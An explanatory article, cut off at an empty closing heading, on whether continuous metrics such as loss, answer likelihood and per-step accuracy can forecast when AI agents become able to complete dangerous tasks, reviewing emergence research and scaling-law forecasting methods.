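# Whether continuous surrogate metrics predict success on dangerous AI tasks

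## What surrogate metrics are and what they are asked to predict

A surrogate metric is an easily measured quantity that changes gradually and that evaluators of AI systems use in place of the outcome they care about. Here, that outcome is whether a system can carry out a dangerous task from start to finish, such as breaking into a company's network. Direct tests of such tasks are expensive, sometimes hazardous, and for a long time not very informative, because successive models all score zero until one succeeds. Meanwhile, other measurements of the same models keep rising: the probability a model gives to a correct answer, its success rate over many thousands of attempts, its average score across benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the share of a task's steps it completes, and the length of task it can manage. If one of these had a known relation to success on the whole task, developers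 and governments would have time to prepare.

### How a language model scores text

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" becomes 0.77.

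The same numbers can grade a text that the model did not write. The probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over a page of text such products become vanishingly small, so researchers take logarithms and add them up: −0.82 and −0.26 make −1.08, the log-likelihood of the continuation. Reverse the sign and divide by the number of tokens, and the result, 0.54, is the cross-entropy loss:

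loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

T is the number of tokens, and the model computes each token's probability from all the text before it. A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model had given every token a probability of 1. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to lower this loss on a very large body of text.

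Loss is attractive to forecasters because it falls so regularly as developers add parameters, data and computing power together. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this decline as close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude. A formula fitted to such a trend is called a scaling law.

People who deploy a model care more about its performance on downstream tasks, the ones it is tested on after training, than about its loss. Scoring on these tasks is usually harsher. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps from loss to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01, with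 the remaining 0.90 going to tokens that are not options. The evaluator discards those tokens and rescales the option probabilities to 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10. Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. Here that is C, so the model scores 0.

If a slightly better model gives A a probability of 0.041 and leaves the other three unchanged, the log-likelihood of the right answer rises from −3.5 to −3.2, while accuracy goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the rescaled probabilities and the truth, falls from 0.70 to 0.57 (lower is better). Log-likelihood and the Brier score are continuous measures, whereas accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1.

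### Whole tasks, done or not done

The dangerous tasks that worry evaluators mostly involve agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. A single task can take hundreds of these turns. End-to-end success means the agent completes the whole task unaided, and it is scored as pass or fail. For a graded score, testers can instead count milestones, which are intermediate stages they can check one by one.

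A task is dangerous if completing it would let people cause serious harm that they could not otherwise cause. In cyber operations, an example is starting outside an organisation's network and taking control of a protected machine, finding every vulnerability without help. In biology, an example would be taking someone without specialist training from an intention to a working pathogen, including planning, getting supplies, laboratory work and fixing mistakes. Autonomous replication means that a system obtains computing power, installs a working copy of itself there and keeps it running without help.

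All three are long chains of steps, and a pass/fail score shows almost nothing about how far an agent got. An agent that crosses most of a network but stops one machine short of the target scores zero, the same as an agent that never logs in.

### The 2022 reports of sudden abilities

Interest in surrogates grew out of the observation that a model's loss can fall smoothly with scale while its performance on particular tasks jumps suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, pointed this out in early 2022. Versions of GPT-3, a model family from OpenAI, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season, because any one task is a small part of what a model does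 and performance on it can change quickly while the average barely changes. Their examples were harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way and be hard to anticipate.

BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, added further cases the same year. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), the BIG-bench researchers scored tasks on their "breakthroughness" and had already noticed that some of the leaps vanished under metrics that give partial credit.

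*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that became standard. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Their appendix lists 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 on which no model beat guessing; the other 40 fitted none of these descriptions. The sorting involved judgement, since "near-random" has no exact cutoff, and they found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent.

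The 45 flat tasks are the closest match on that list to a dangerous task that every current model fails. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores that all sit at chance level. But the flat scores did not mean that the skills were far off. Python programming was among the flat tasks, and Berti and colleagues quote a score of 93.7% on a code-generation test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model.

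For six emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues also plotted cross-entropy loss beside the usual scores, across a family of Google models called LaMDA. In models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations), the usual scores were near chance, but the loss was already improving. The small models were therefore getting better in a way that accuracy did not show, and surrogate metrics are appealing because they can detect this kind of improvement. However, Wei and colleagues added that the analysis gave them no way to predict the scale at which the usual scores would jump. Later work on surrogates has largely been an attempt to make that prediction possible.

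The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), attributes the abruptness to the researchers' choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) disputes this. It rescored two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer, and found that scores still improved only once pre-training loss had dropped below a certain level. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not others, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures.

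Smoother metrics are attractive for safety because a dangerous skill that appears without warning leaves no time to build safeguards. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that future research could identify "loss thresholds" at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, so that developers would know when in a training run to expect them. This would require more than a smooth metric, because a steadily rising curve is useless as a warning if nobody knows which point on it corresponds to a successful intrusion.

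### Four things "predict" can mean

Claims that a metric "predicts" dangerous ability can mean very different things. In rising order of difficulty, they are ranking, estimating, extrapolating and dating.

**Ranking** concerns models that have already been tested. The evaluator sorts them by the surrogate and by success on the dangerous task, then compares the two orders. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when the orders match exactly. A metric that ranks well can help an evaluator choose which of several models to put through an expensive full test.

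**Estimating** means using the results of similar models to predict the score of a model that nobody has run on the dangerous task. A fair check is to hide one model's result and predict it from the rest. It is difficult to decide which models are similar. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both were larger and used more training compute. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Estimates based on PaLM's size or training compute would have been wrong on all 14 tasks.

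**Extrapolating** means predicting the success of models stronger than any in the data, so the relation between surrogate and success has to hold in a range where nobody has checked it. A test called Word in Context, which asks about the meaning of a word in different sentences, shows how extrapolation can fail. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and so did DeepMind's Chinchilla, at about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs without any such redesign. A test of extrapolation therefore has to hold back the strongest models, because holding back models at random tests only estimation.

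Even a perfect extrapolation may give only the probability that the next training run will learn a task. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained hundreds of small models that were identical except for their random starting points. Near the scale where an ability appears, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The probability of a run being in the successful cluster rose smoothly with scale. The same limit would apply to large models if they behave the same way, which is hard to check because training them is expensive.

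**Dating** means predicting when a model will first be able to do the task. It requires the extrapolation and a forecast of how fast the surrogate itself will rise over the coming months. It also requires choosing the success rate that counts as "able" and allowing for elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training.

The distance between ranking and dating is easy to underrate. The five models below are invented; a new one appears every six months.

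| Model | Release | Surrogate score | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | 40 | 1% |
| B | month 6 | 50 | 2% |
| C | month 12 | 60 | 4% |
| D | month 18 | 70 | 8% |
| E | month 24 | 80 | 55% |

The surrogate ranks all five models perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1. But a forecaster in month 18 has only models A to D, and she wants to know when a model will succeed half the time. The surrogate has gained ten points per release, so she correctly predicts that the next score will be 80. The success rate has doubled with every release, so she projects 16%, 32% and 64%, which puts the 50% crossing in month 36. A colleague instead fits a straight line from A to D, which gains about 2.3 percentage points per release and takes 18 more releases, or nine years, to reach 50%. Model E passes 50% in month 24. The doubling forecast is a year late and the straight-line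 forecast is eight and a half years late, although both forecasters predicted the surrogate score exactly.

Suppose instead that model E had scored 9%. The doubling forecast would now be too early, but the rank correlation would still be 1, as it would for any score above 8%, because it depends only on the order of the models. Timing depends on the size of the next increase, so a high rank correlation is not evidence about timing.

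The 50% threshold was a choice. Model D succeeds on 8% of attempts, so an attacker who can try ten times and needs to succeed only once will do so about 57% of the time if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.92¹⁰). By that definition, the task became feasible in month 18, and a better harness around model C might have made it feasible another six months earlier.

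## Why smooth improvement in single steps can produce a sharp rise in whole-task success

When every step of a long task has to go right, a model that gets a little better at each step can move from almost always failing the task to usually completing it, with no sudden change in the model. This is the core of Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 "mirage" argument. They began with loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss on a token is L, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−L), so that probability rises smoothly. But graders of arithmetic usually require every digit to be correct. The probability of a perfect answer is then roughly the single-token probability raised to the power of the number of tokens, which for long answers stays close to zero before climbing steeply.

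### What the mirage paper re-scored

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers of four or five digits had to match exactly, accuracy showed the familiar sharp rise with model size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. An answer with one wrong digit out of five earned most of the credit, and performance improved smoothly with size.

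"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested models on more questions while keeping accuracy as the metric. A model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. On the larger tests, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results for other model families. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's task writers preferred, at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models. A small network's error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly as the network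 grew, but when they counted a picture as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the network seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 is only one edit away from the correct sum of 9724, although it is off by 7,000. They also object that the plots from the larger tests use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

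With three digits to get right, GPT-3's leap from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition corresponds to a rise from about 43% to 93% per digit, which is still a large gain. Multiplying the success rates of single steps therefore explains only part of a leap when the answer is short, but the dangerous tasks that concern evaluators are much longer.

### Fifty steps that must all succeed

Let q be the probability that a single step succeeds. Assume that q is the same for every step, that no step's outcome affects another's, and that any failure ends the task. The first two steps both succeed with probability q × q, and each further step multiplies the result by q again. For n steps:

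whole-task success = qⁿ

With 50 steps, whole-task success is 1% when q is about 0.912 and 50% when q is about 0.986. On a chart of step scores, a reader could easily mistake this gain of seven percentage points near the top of the scale for a model levelling off. But the failure rate per step drops from 8.8% to 1.4%, a more than sixfold improvement.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to calculate how many steps n a model can complete at a given success rate s: n = ln(s) / ln(q), where q is the model's accuracy on each step. They then gave several 2025 models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a sequence of those words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would be getting 99.99%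 of the steps right and Gemini 99.81%. Few benchmarks could detect that difference in step accuracy, even though GPT-5 could handle 18 times as many words as Gemini.

This steepness also means that small errors in q produce large errors in forecasts. If an evaluator knows only that q lies between 0.98 and 0.99, success on the 50-step task could be anywhere from 36% to 61%. Even estimating q that precisely, to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, takes about 2,300 independent trials of a step. Extrapolating from the tested model to a stronger one adds further uncertainty.

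### When the agent can try again

An agent on a real network often sees that a command has failed and tries something else. Suppose it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both tries fail, so its success rate rises from q to 1 − (1 − q)². At q = 0.912, the new rate is about 0.992, and whole-task success rises from 1% to about 68%. The single-step score stays the same because it measures only first tries.

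| Success rate per try | 10 steps, no retries | 50 steps, no retries | 50 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% | 13% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 88% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 99.5% |

When models can recover from errors, the sharp rise in whole-task success occurs in weaker models. Without retries, success on a 50-step task rises from 1% to 50% as q increases from 0.912 to 0.986. With one retry per step, the same rise occurs between about 0.70 and 0.88. A forecaster who leaves out recovery would therefore date the capability too late, judging the task to be beyond models that can already do it.

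How far this can go is clear from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time; with 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. A model that errs on 1% of moves should fail after about a hundred. Their system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer and the votes are independent, this raises the success rate per step to

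qᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ)

With q = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing a million moves without error, and a lead of four gives 99%. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models that were not trained to reason at length. However, the researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand and gave the model exactly the information each step needed, which is help an intruder would not get.

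Retries also help only if the second attempt has a real chance of succeeding. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) draws on a distinction between idiosyncratic errors, which vary from one sample to the next, and systematic errors, such as gaps in knowledge, which recur in every sample. Suppose that half of the failures at q = 0.912 are systematic, so retrying them always fails. One retry per step then raises whole-task success from 1% to about 9%, far below 68%. Some mistakes also rule out a retry. For example, a failed exploit may crash the target or alert its defenders.

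### When failures share a cause, or one step is much harder

The other weak assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that this "is not true", but defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves. Its estimate of whole-task success can be too high or too low.

The estimate qⁿ is too low when failures cluster in the same attempts. This can happen because one misunderstanding, such as misreading the network's layout, can spoil a whole attempt. If a model understands the set-up on half of its attempts and gets 99% of steps right on those, but misunderstands it on the other half and gets 83.4% right, its average step score is 0.912, as before. Its success rate on a 50-step task, however, is about 30%, because it completes about 61% of the attempts where it understands the set-up and almost none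 of the others. If every attempt went entirely right or entirely wrong, an average step score of 0.912 would mean 91.2% success on the whole task.

Raising the average step success rate to the power of the number of steps overestimates whole-task success when the steps differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 49 routine steps, each with a 99.9% success rate, and one hard step, such as finding an unknown vulnerability, with a 5% success rate. The average is 98%, for which the formula gives 36%, but the true figure is just under 5%. Perfecting the routine steps would raise it only to 5%. Raising the hard step to 90% instead would raise whole-task success to 86%, while the average step score would move only from 98.0% to 99.7%. Whole-task success here follows success on the hard step almost exactly, so the average score is nearly useless as a surrogate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite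 Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result, that the hardest steps eventually determine how fast multi-step success grows.

Step success can also decline as the task gets longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, Grok 4 and other leading models of that year simple repetitive tasks without tools, such as shifting every letter of a string one place in the alphabet. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, accuracy would decay exponentially with length. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task. In the formula they adopted, the error rate per step grows by a constant factor with each extra unit of task length. With a base error rate of 0.1% and a factor of 1.05, which is within the range they fitted, a model gets 98.5% of ten-step tasks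 right. Extrapolating from that result with a constant error rate would give 93% at 50 steps, but the formula gives 58%.

Hou and colleagues interpret the pattern as earlier steps affecting later ones, but the curves alone do not establish this. Independent errors that become more common on longer tasks would produce the same curves, and Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue instead that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and produce a wrong output once they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of such tasks, with some exceptions. So accuracy on long tasks may follow a regular law even where qⁿ does not fit.

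Sinha and colleagues found direct evidence that mistakes lead to further mistakes. They had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the model's next additions were. Larger models were no less prone to this, but versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected. The effect makes no difference to the outcome if a single error fails the task. It matters when recovery is possible, because an agent that has just made a mistake may be less reliable when it needs to fix it. Step scores averaged over whole transcripts also understate how accurate the model is when it has made no earlier mistakes, because they include steps taken after the first mistake.

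### Does a smoother metric explain the jump away?

Hu and colleagues reject the claim that the choice of metric accounts for emergence. They argue that exact match is what people want, and that a smoother score does not explain why exact match suddenly rises. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, takes the same view. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23, where the only useful answer is 38 and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. The objection is stronger for an intrusion, because an attacker who needs one particular machine does not have it until the last step succeeds.

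The best reply is that the jump is real but may still be predictable. Wei writes that a smooth surrogate would be very significant if it let researchers predict the metric that jumps, though at the time he had seen no substantial evidence of one that did. The dispute involves three separate claims: that the underlying ability grows smoothly, that whole-task success rises steeply, and that forecasters can predict the rise.

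Whether the underlying ability grows smoothly has to be tested, and results differ by task. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on it. The models began to memorise the biographies abruptly, and the transition appeared even in loss. Wei also points to a kink in the loss curve for transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage," Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2024).

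The steep rise in whole-task success needs much less evidence, because it follows from arithmetic whenever a task has many steps and mistakes are hard to undo. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares it to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As she trains, it is true both that her jump height increases gradually and that her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty over a short period.

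Predictability does not follow from either of these claims. A 2023 news article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, combined them under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". The paper behind the article concludes only that continuous metrics are "probably better" for forecasting, and that some reported abilities, not all, look like mirages. The strongest early evidence that a forecast can work comes from the paper's critics. Hu and colleagues sampled very large numbers of answers to measure tiny success rates in small models, and closely predicted how well a larger one would write code. They add that on some other tasks progress sped up as models grew, in a way they could fit afterwards but not predict.

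Forecasting success on a long task from its steps also requires knowing what the steps are. Windows on Theory observes that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before somebody has solved it. Suppose four successive hypothetical models fail on 16%, 8%, 4% and 2% of steps, so the failure rate halves each time. On a 50-step task without retries, they succeed 0.02%, 1.5%, 13% and 36% of the time. A forecaster who knew the first two failure rates and the correct number of steps could have predicted the last two results. If the task really has 80 steps, however, the fourth model succeeds 20% of the time. If the task has 50 steps but the agent can retry each one once, the first model already succeeds 27% of the time, a level the forecast doesn't reach until the fourth model.

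## Predicting benchmark accuracy from training loss and answer likelihood

Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks is much easier to forecast than success at a 50-step intrusion. Each question takes a single step, and the evaluator can compute a model's loss on the right answer even when the model picks a wrong one. Developers also want these forecasts because large training runs are expensive, and they would like to know what score to expect before starting one.

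### Two fitted curves

Developers usually forecast a large model's benchmark accuracy by training a set of small models and fitting two curves to their results. The first curve relates the resources used in training to the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers, and the second relates that loss to accuracy. Developers read the large model's expected loss off the first curve, then use the second to convert it to a predicted accuracy.

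For the first curve, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five quantities come from fitting the formula to the small models. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, so E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

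The second curve is S-shaped, because a weak model guesses, a strong one gets nearly everything right, and most of the improvement happens in between. For MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the fitted curve is

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83 × (loss − 0.62)))

A loss of 1.2 corresponds to 30% accuracy, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points when the loss falls to 1.0, and by another 12 when it falls by the same amount again, to 0.8.

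The steeper this curve is, the more an error in the first stage changes the predicted accuracy. Near the middle of the MMLU curve, a loss forecast that is 0.05 too high lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4 points. The curve is much steeper for HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, and the same error lowers the predicted accuracy by about 11 points.

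### How accurate the forecasts were

Meta used this method before training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs and fitted the two curves for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The final model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times as many as the largest small run. The researchers called the forecast "quite accurate" and said it only slightly underestimated the final score.

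That is a long extrapolation, but only the loss had to be extrapolated the whole way. To fit the second curve, Meta added results from the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs and so showed what happens to accuracy at lower loss. Existing models can't provide such data for a task they all fail.

Bhagia and colleagues tried to forecast more benchmarks with less compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. The ladder used about 1% of the compute of the two target models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts were within about 2 points of the true accuracy. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

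The worst predictions were for ARC Challenge, which Meta had forecast well. They were 10 and 11 points too low. Underprediction is the more worrying error for safety because the model turns out stronger than its developers expected. Loss also predicted accuracy on ARC Challenge poorly for a later model, OLMo-3-7B. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports typical errors of 13 and 7 points for two loss-based fits, compared with 2 points for the alternative metric it proposes.

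Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of their largest ladder model varied across its last ten checkpoints. Benchmarks with noisier loss tended to have larger second-stage errors (a correlation of 0.82), so a forecaster can get some idea of which predictions to trust before the large model is trained.

### The same questions in a different format

These results depend on how the evaluator asks the question. Bhagia and colleagues gave the model a question without the list of options, computed the loss on the text of each possible answer, and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more familiar exam format, the model sees all the options and has to give the letter of the right one. Small models score at chance in this format even when their loss on the correct answer text is falling.

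In the letter format, the OLMo 2 models' accuracy stayed at chance early in training, then rose sharply, then rose slowly, and no S-curve fitted the whole path. For each model, the sharp rise came at the same point on every benchmark, at around 70,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. This timing suggests that the models had learned the general skill of answering by letter, rather than eight subjects at once.

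Bhagia and colleagues eventually predicted MMLU accuracy in this format to within half a point, but they had to fit the second curve on the target models themselves after the jump. They used results from up to halfway through training for the smaller model and a quarter of the way through for the larger. A developer could still use such a forecast to decide whether to finish a run. But it does not predict the jump, which is what someone watching for a dangerous ability would most want to foresee.

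### Whether the middle step is worth having

If the aim is to predict accuracy from compute, the forecaster could skip the loss and fit one curve directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that this works better. After rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, they fit

−log(accuracy) = A / Cᵅ

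where C is training compute. Suppose a model scores 10% and α is 0.2. The formula then gives 23% for a model with ten times the compute and 40% for one with a hundred times.

On held-out larger models, this law was off by about 2% of the true score on average, while two versions of the two-stage method were off by more than 6%. The two-stage curves often fit the small models more closely but predicted the large ones less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple attribute this to the second curve amplifying errors in the loss forecast.

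Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, reporting average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one stage. But their one-stage formula had seven free parameters, compared with two in the Apple formula, and was fitted to only 16 models. On one benchmark, the fitted formula did not depend on model size. They also extrapolated much further. Their OLMo 2 targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the top ladder model, whereas the largest model in the Apple test used at most 6.7 times the compute of the models used for the fit. A simple direct law looks better at short range, but the comparison has little bearing on forecasts several model generations ahead.

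### How wrong answers spoil the signal

Forecasters find accuracy harder to predict than loss, whichever curve they use. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues traced where predictability is lost, using five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely scores followed training compute across the models in a family, and they repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns a log-likelihood into a mark of right or wrong.

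On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-likelihood of the right answer. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities does not change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. The main drop came from rescaling the probabilities over the listed options, which left only about 40% of the questions with a correlation above 0.75. Converting to the Brier score made little further difference, and converting to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

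Rescaling does this because it makes the score depend partly on how much probability the model gives to three particular wrong answers, which can rise or fall as models grow. The log-likelihood of the right answer depends only on the probability of that answer. The four models below are invented, and each has ten times the training compute of the one before.

| Model | Probability of right answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Log-likelihood of right answer | Rescaled probability of right answer | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy |
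|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | −3.9 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | −3.2 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | −2.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.20, 0.03, 0.01 | −1.8 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0 |

The probability of the right answer doubles from each model to the next, so a forecaster could predict the fifth model's log-likelihood with some confidence. But in models 2 and 4 a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, so accuracy flips back and forth. The Brier score is continuous, so it shows how far ahead the wrong answer is, but it fluctuates too because it is calculated from the same rescaled probabilities. Giving partial credit therefore does not by itself make progress predictable, since a continuous metric can still jump from one model to the next.

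Schaeffer and colleagues found that wrong answers usually gain probability along with right ones as compute increases. A plausible reason is that stronger models are better at recognising what kind of answer a question requires. But among questions where the right answer has a given probability, the probability of the wrong answers varies by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends accurately.

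Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the loss on the right answer with a loss that also counts the wrong ones. This improved the second stage because the new loss is closer to what accuracy measures. But the complete forecasts got worse on average, with errors of about 9 and 10 points on MMLU instead of less than 1. The new loss varies so little that on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a value of 0.69 means guessing and 0.65 means 83% accuracy. A tiny error in the first stage therefore causes a large error in the predicted accuracy. Forecasters have to choose between a loss that is closer to accuracy and one that is easier to extrapolate as compute grows.

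The correlations in the 2024 paper are for single questions, and averages over whole benchmarks are easier to predict. Krajewski and colleagues found that log-probability, loss and the Brier score all tracked average accuracy closely within their own set of models. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly argue that fluctuations in wrong answers do not simply cancel out in an average, but the OLMo ladder's MMLU forecasts show that an average over 14,000 questions can still be regular enough to predict. Predicting whether a particular intrusion will succeed is more like predicting the answer to one question than predicting an MMLU score. A developer who can predict average performance on a large set of hacking problems may still be unable to predict which of them the next model will solve.

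### How many benchmarks follow a trend

Published successes might also make benchmarks look more predictable than they are if researchers mostly report the ones that work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted performance against loss for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved along a predictable line. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before improving suddenly.

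The 39% figure depends on how Lourie and colleagues defined predictability. They counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Some of the breakthrough tasks might fit an S-curve, although the researchers point out that S-curves are hard to extrapolate from their flat part. The result does not refute Gadre and colleagues, whose main forecasts were for an average over many tasks rather than for each one, but it undermines the assumption that a new task will scale smoothly because the average does.

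Training losses can't be compared directly between models trained on different data, so researchers measure loss on a common validation text. The choice of that text can change how loss appears to relate to benchmark accuracy. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using the same models and test scores with different validation texts. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with loss measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared far better at the same loss when it was measured on a collection of computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the validation text reversed which group appeared to be ahead.

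Test details can have a similar effect. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in Gadre and colleagues' data, but followed a clean trend in a later study with a different set-up, including more answer options per question. The later study seemed to show no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues say their conclusion applies to "current practice". They compare scaling laws to early neural networks, which were notoriously difficult to train until researchers learned to do it reliably, and think better ways of measuring and fitting scaling laws might overcome similar difficulties. Their data also came from only two research projects, which may share unnoticed biases.

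### Thresholds, early signs and luck

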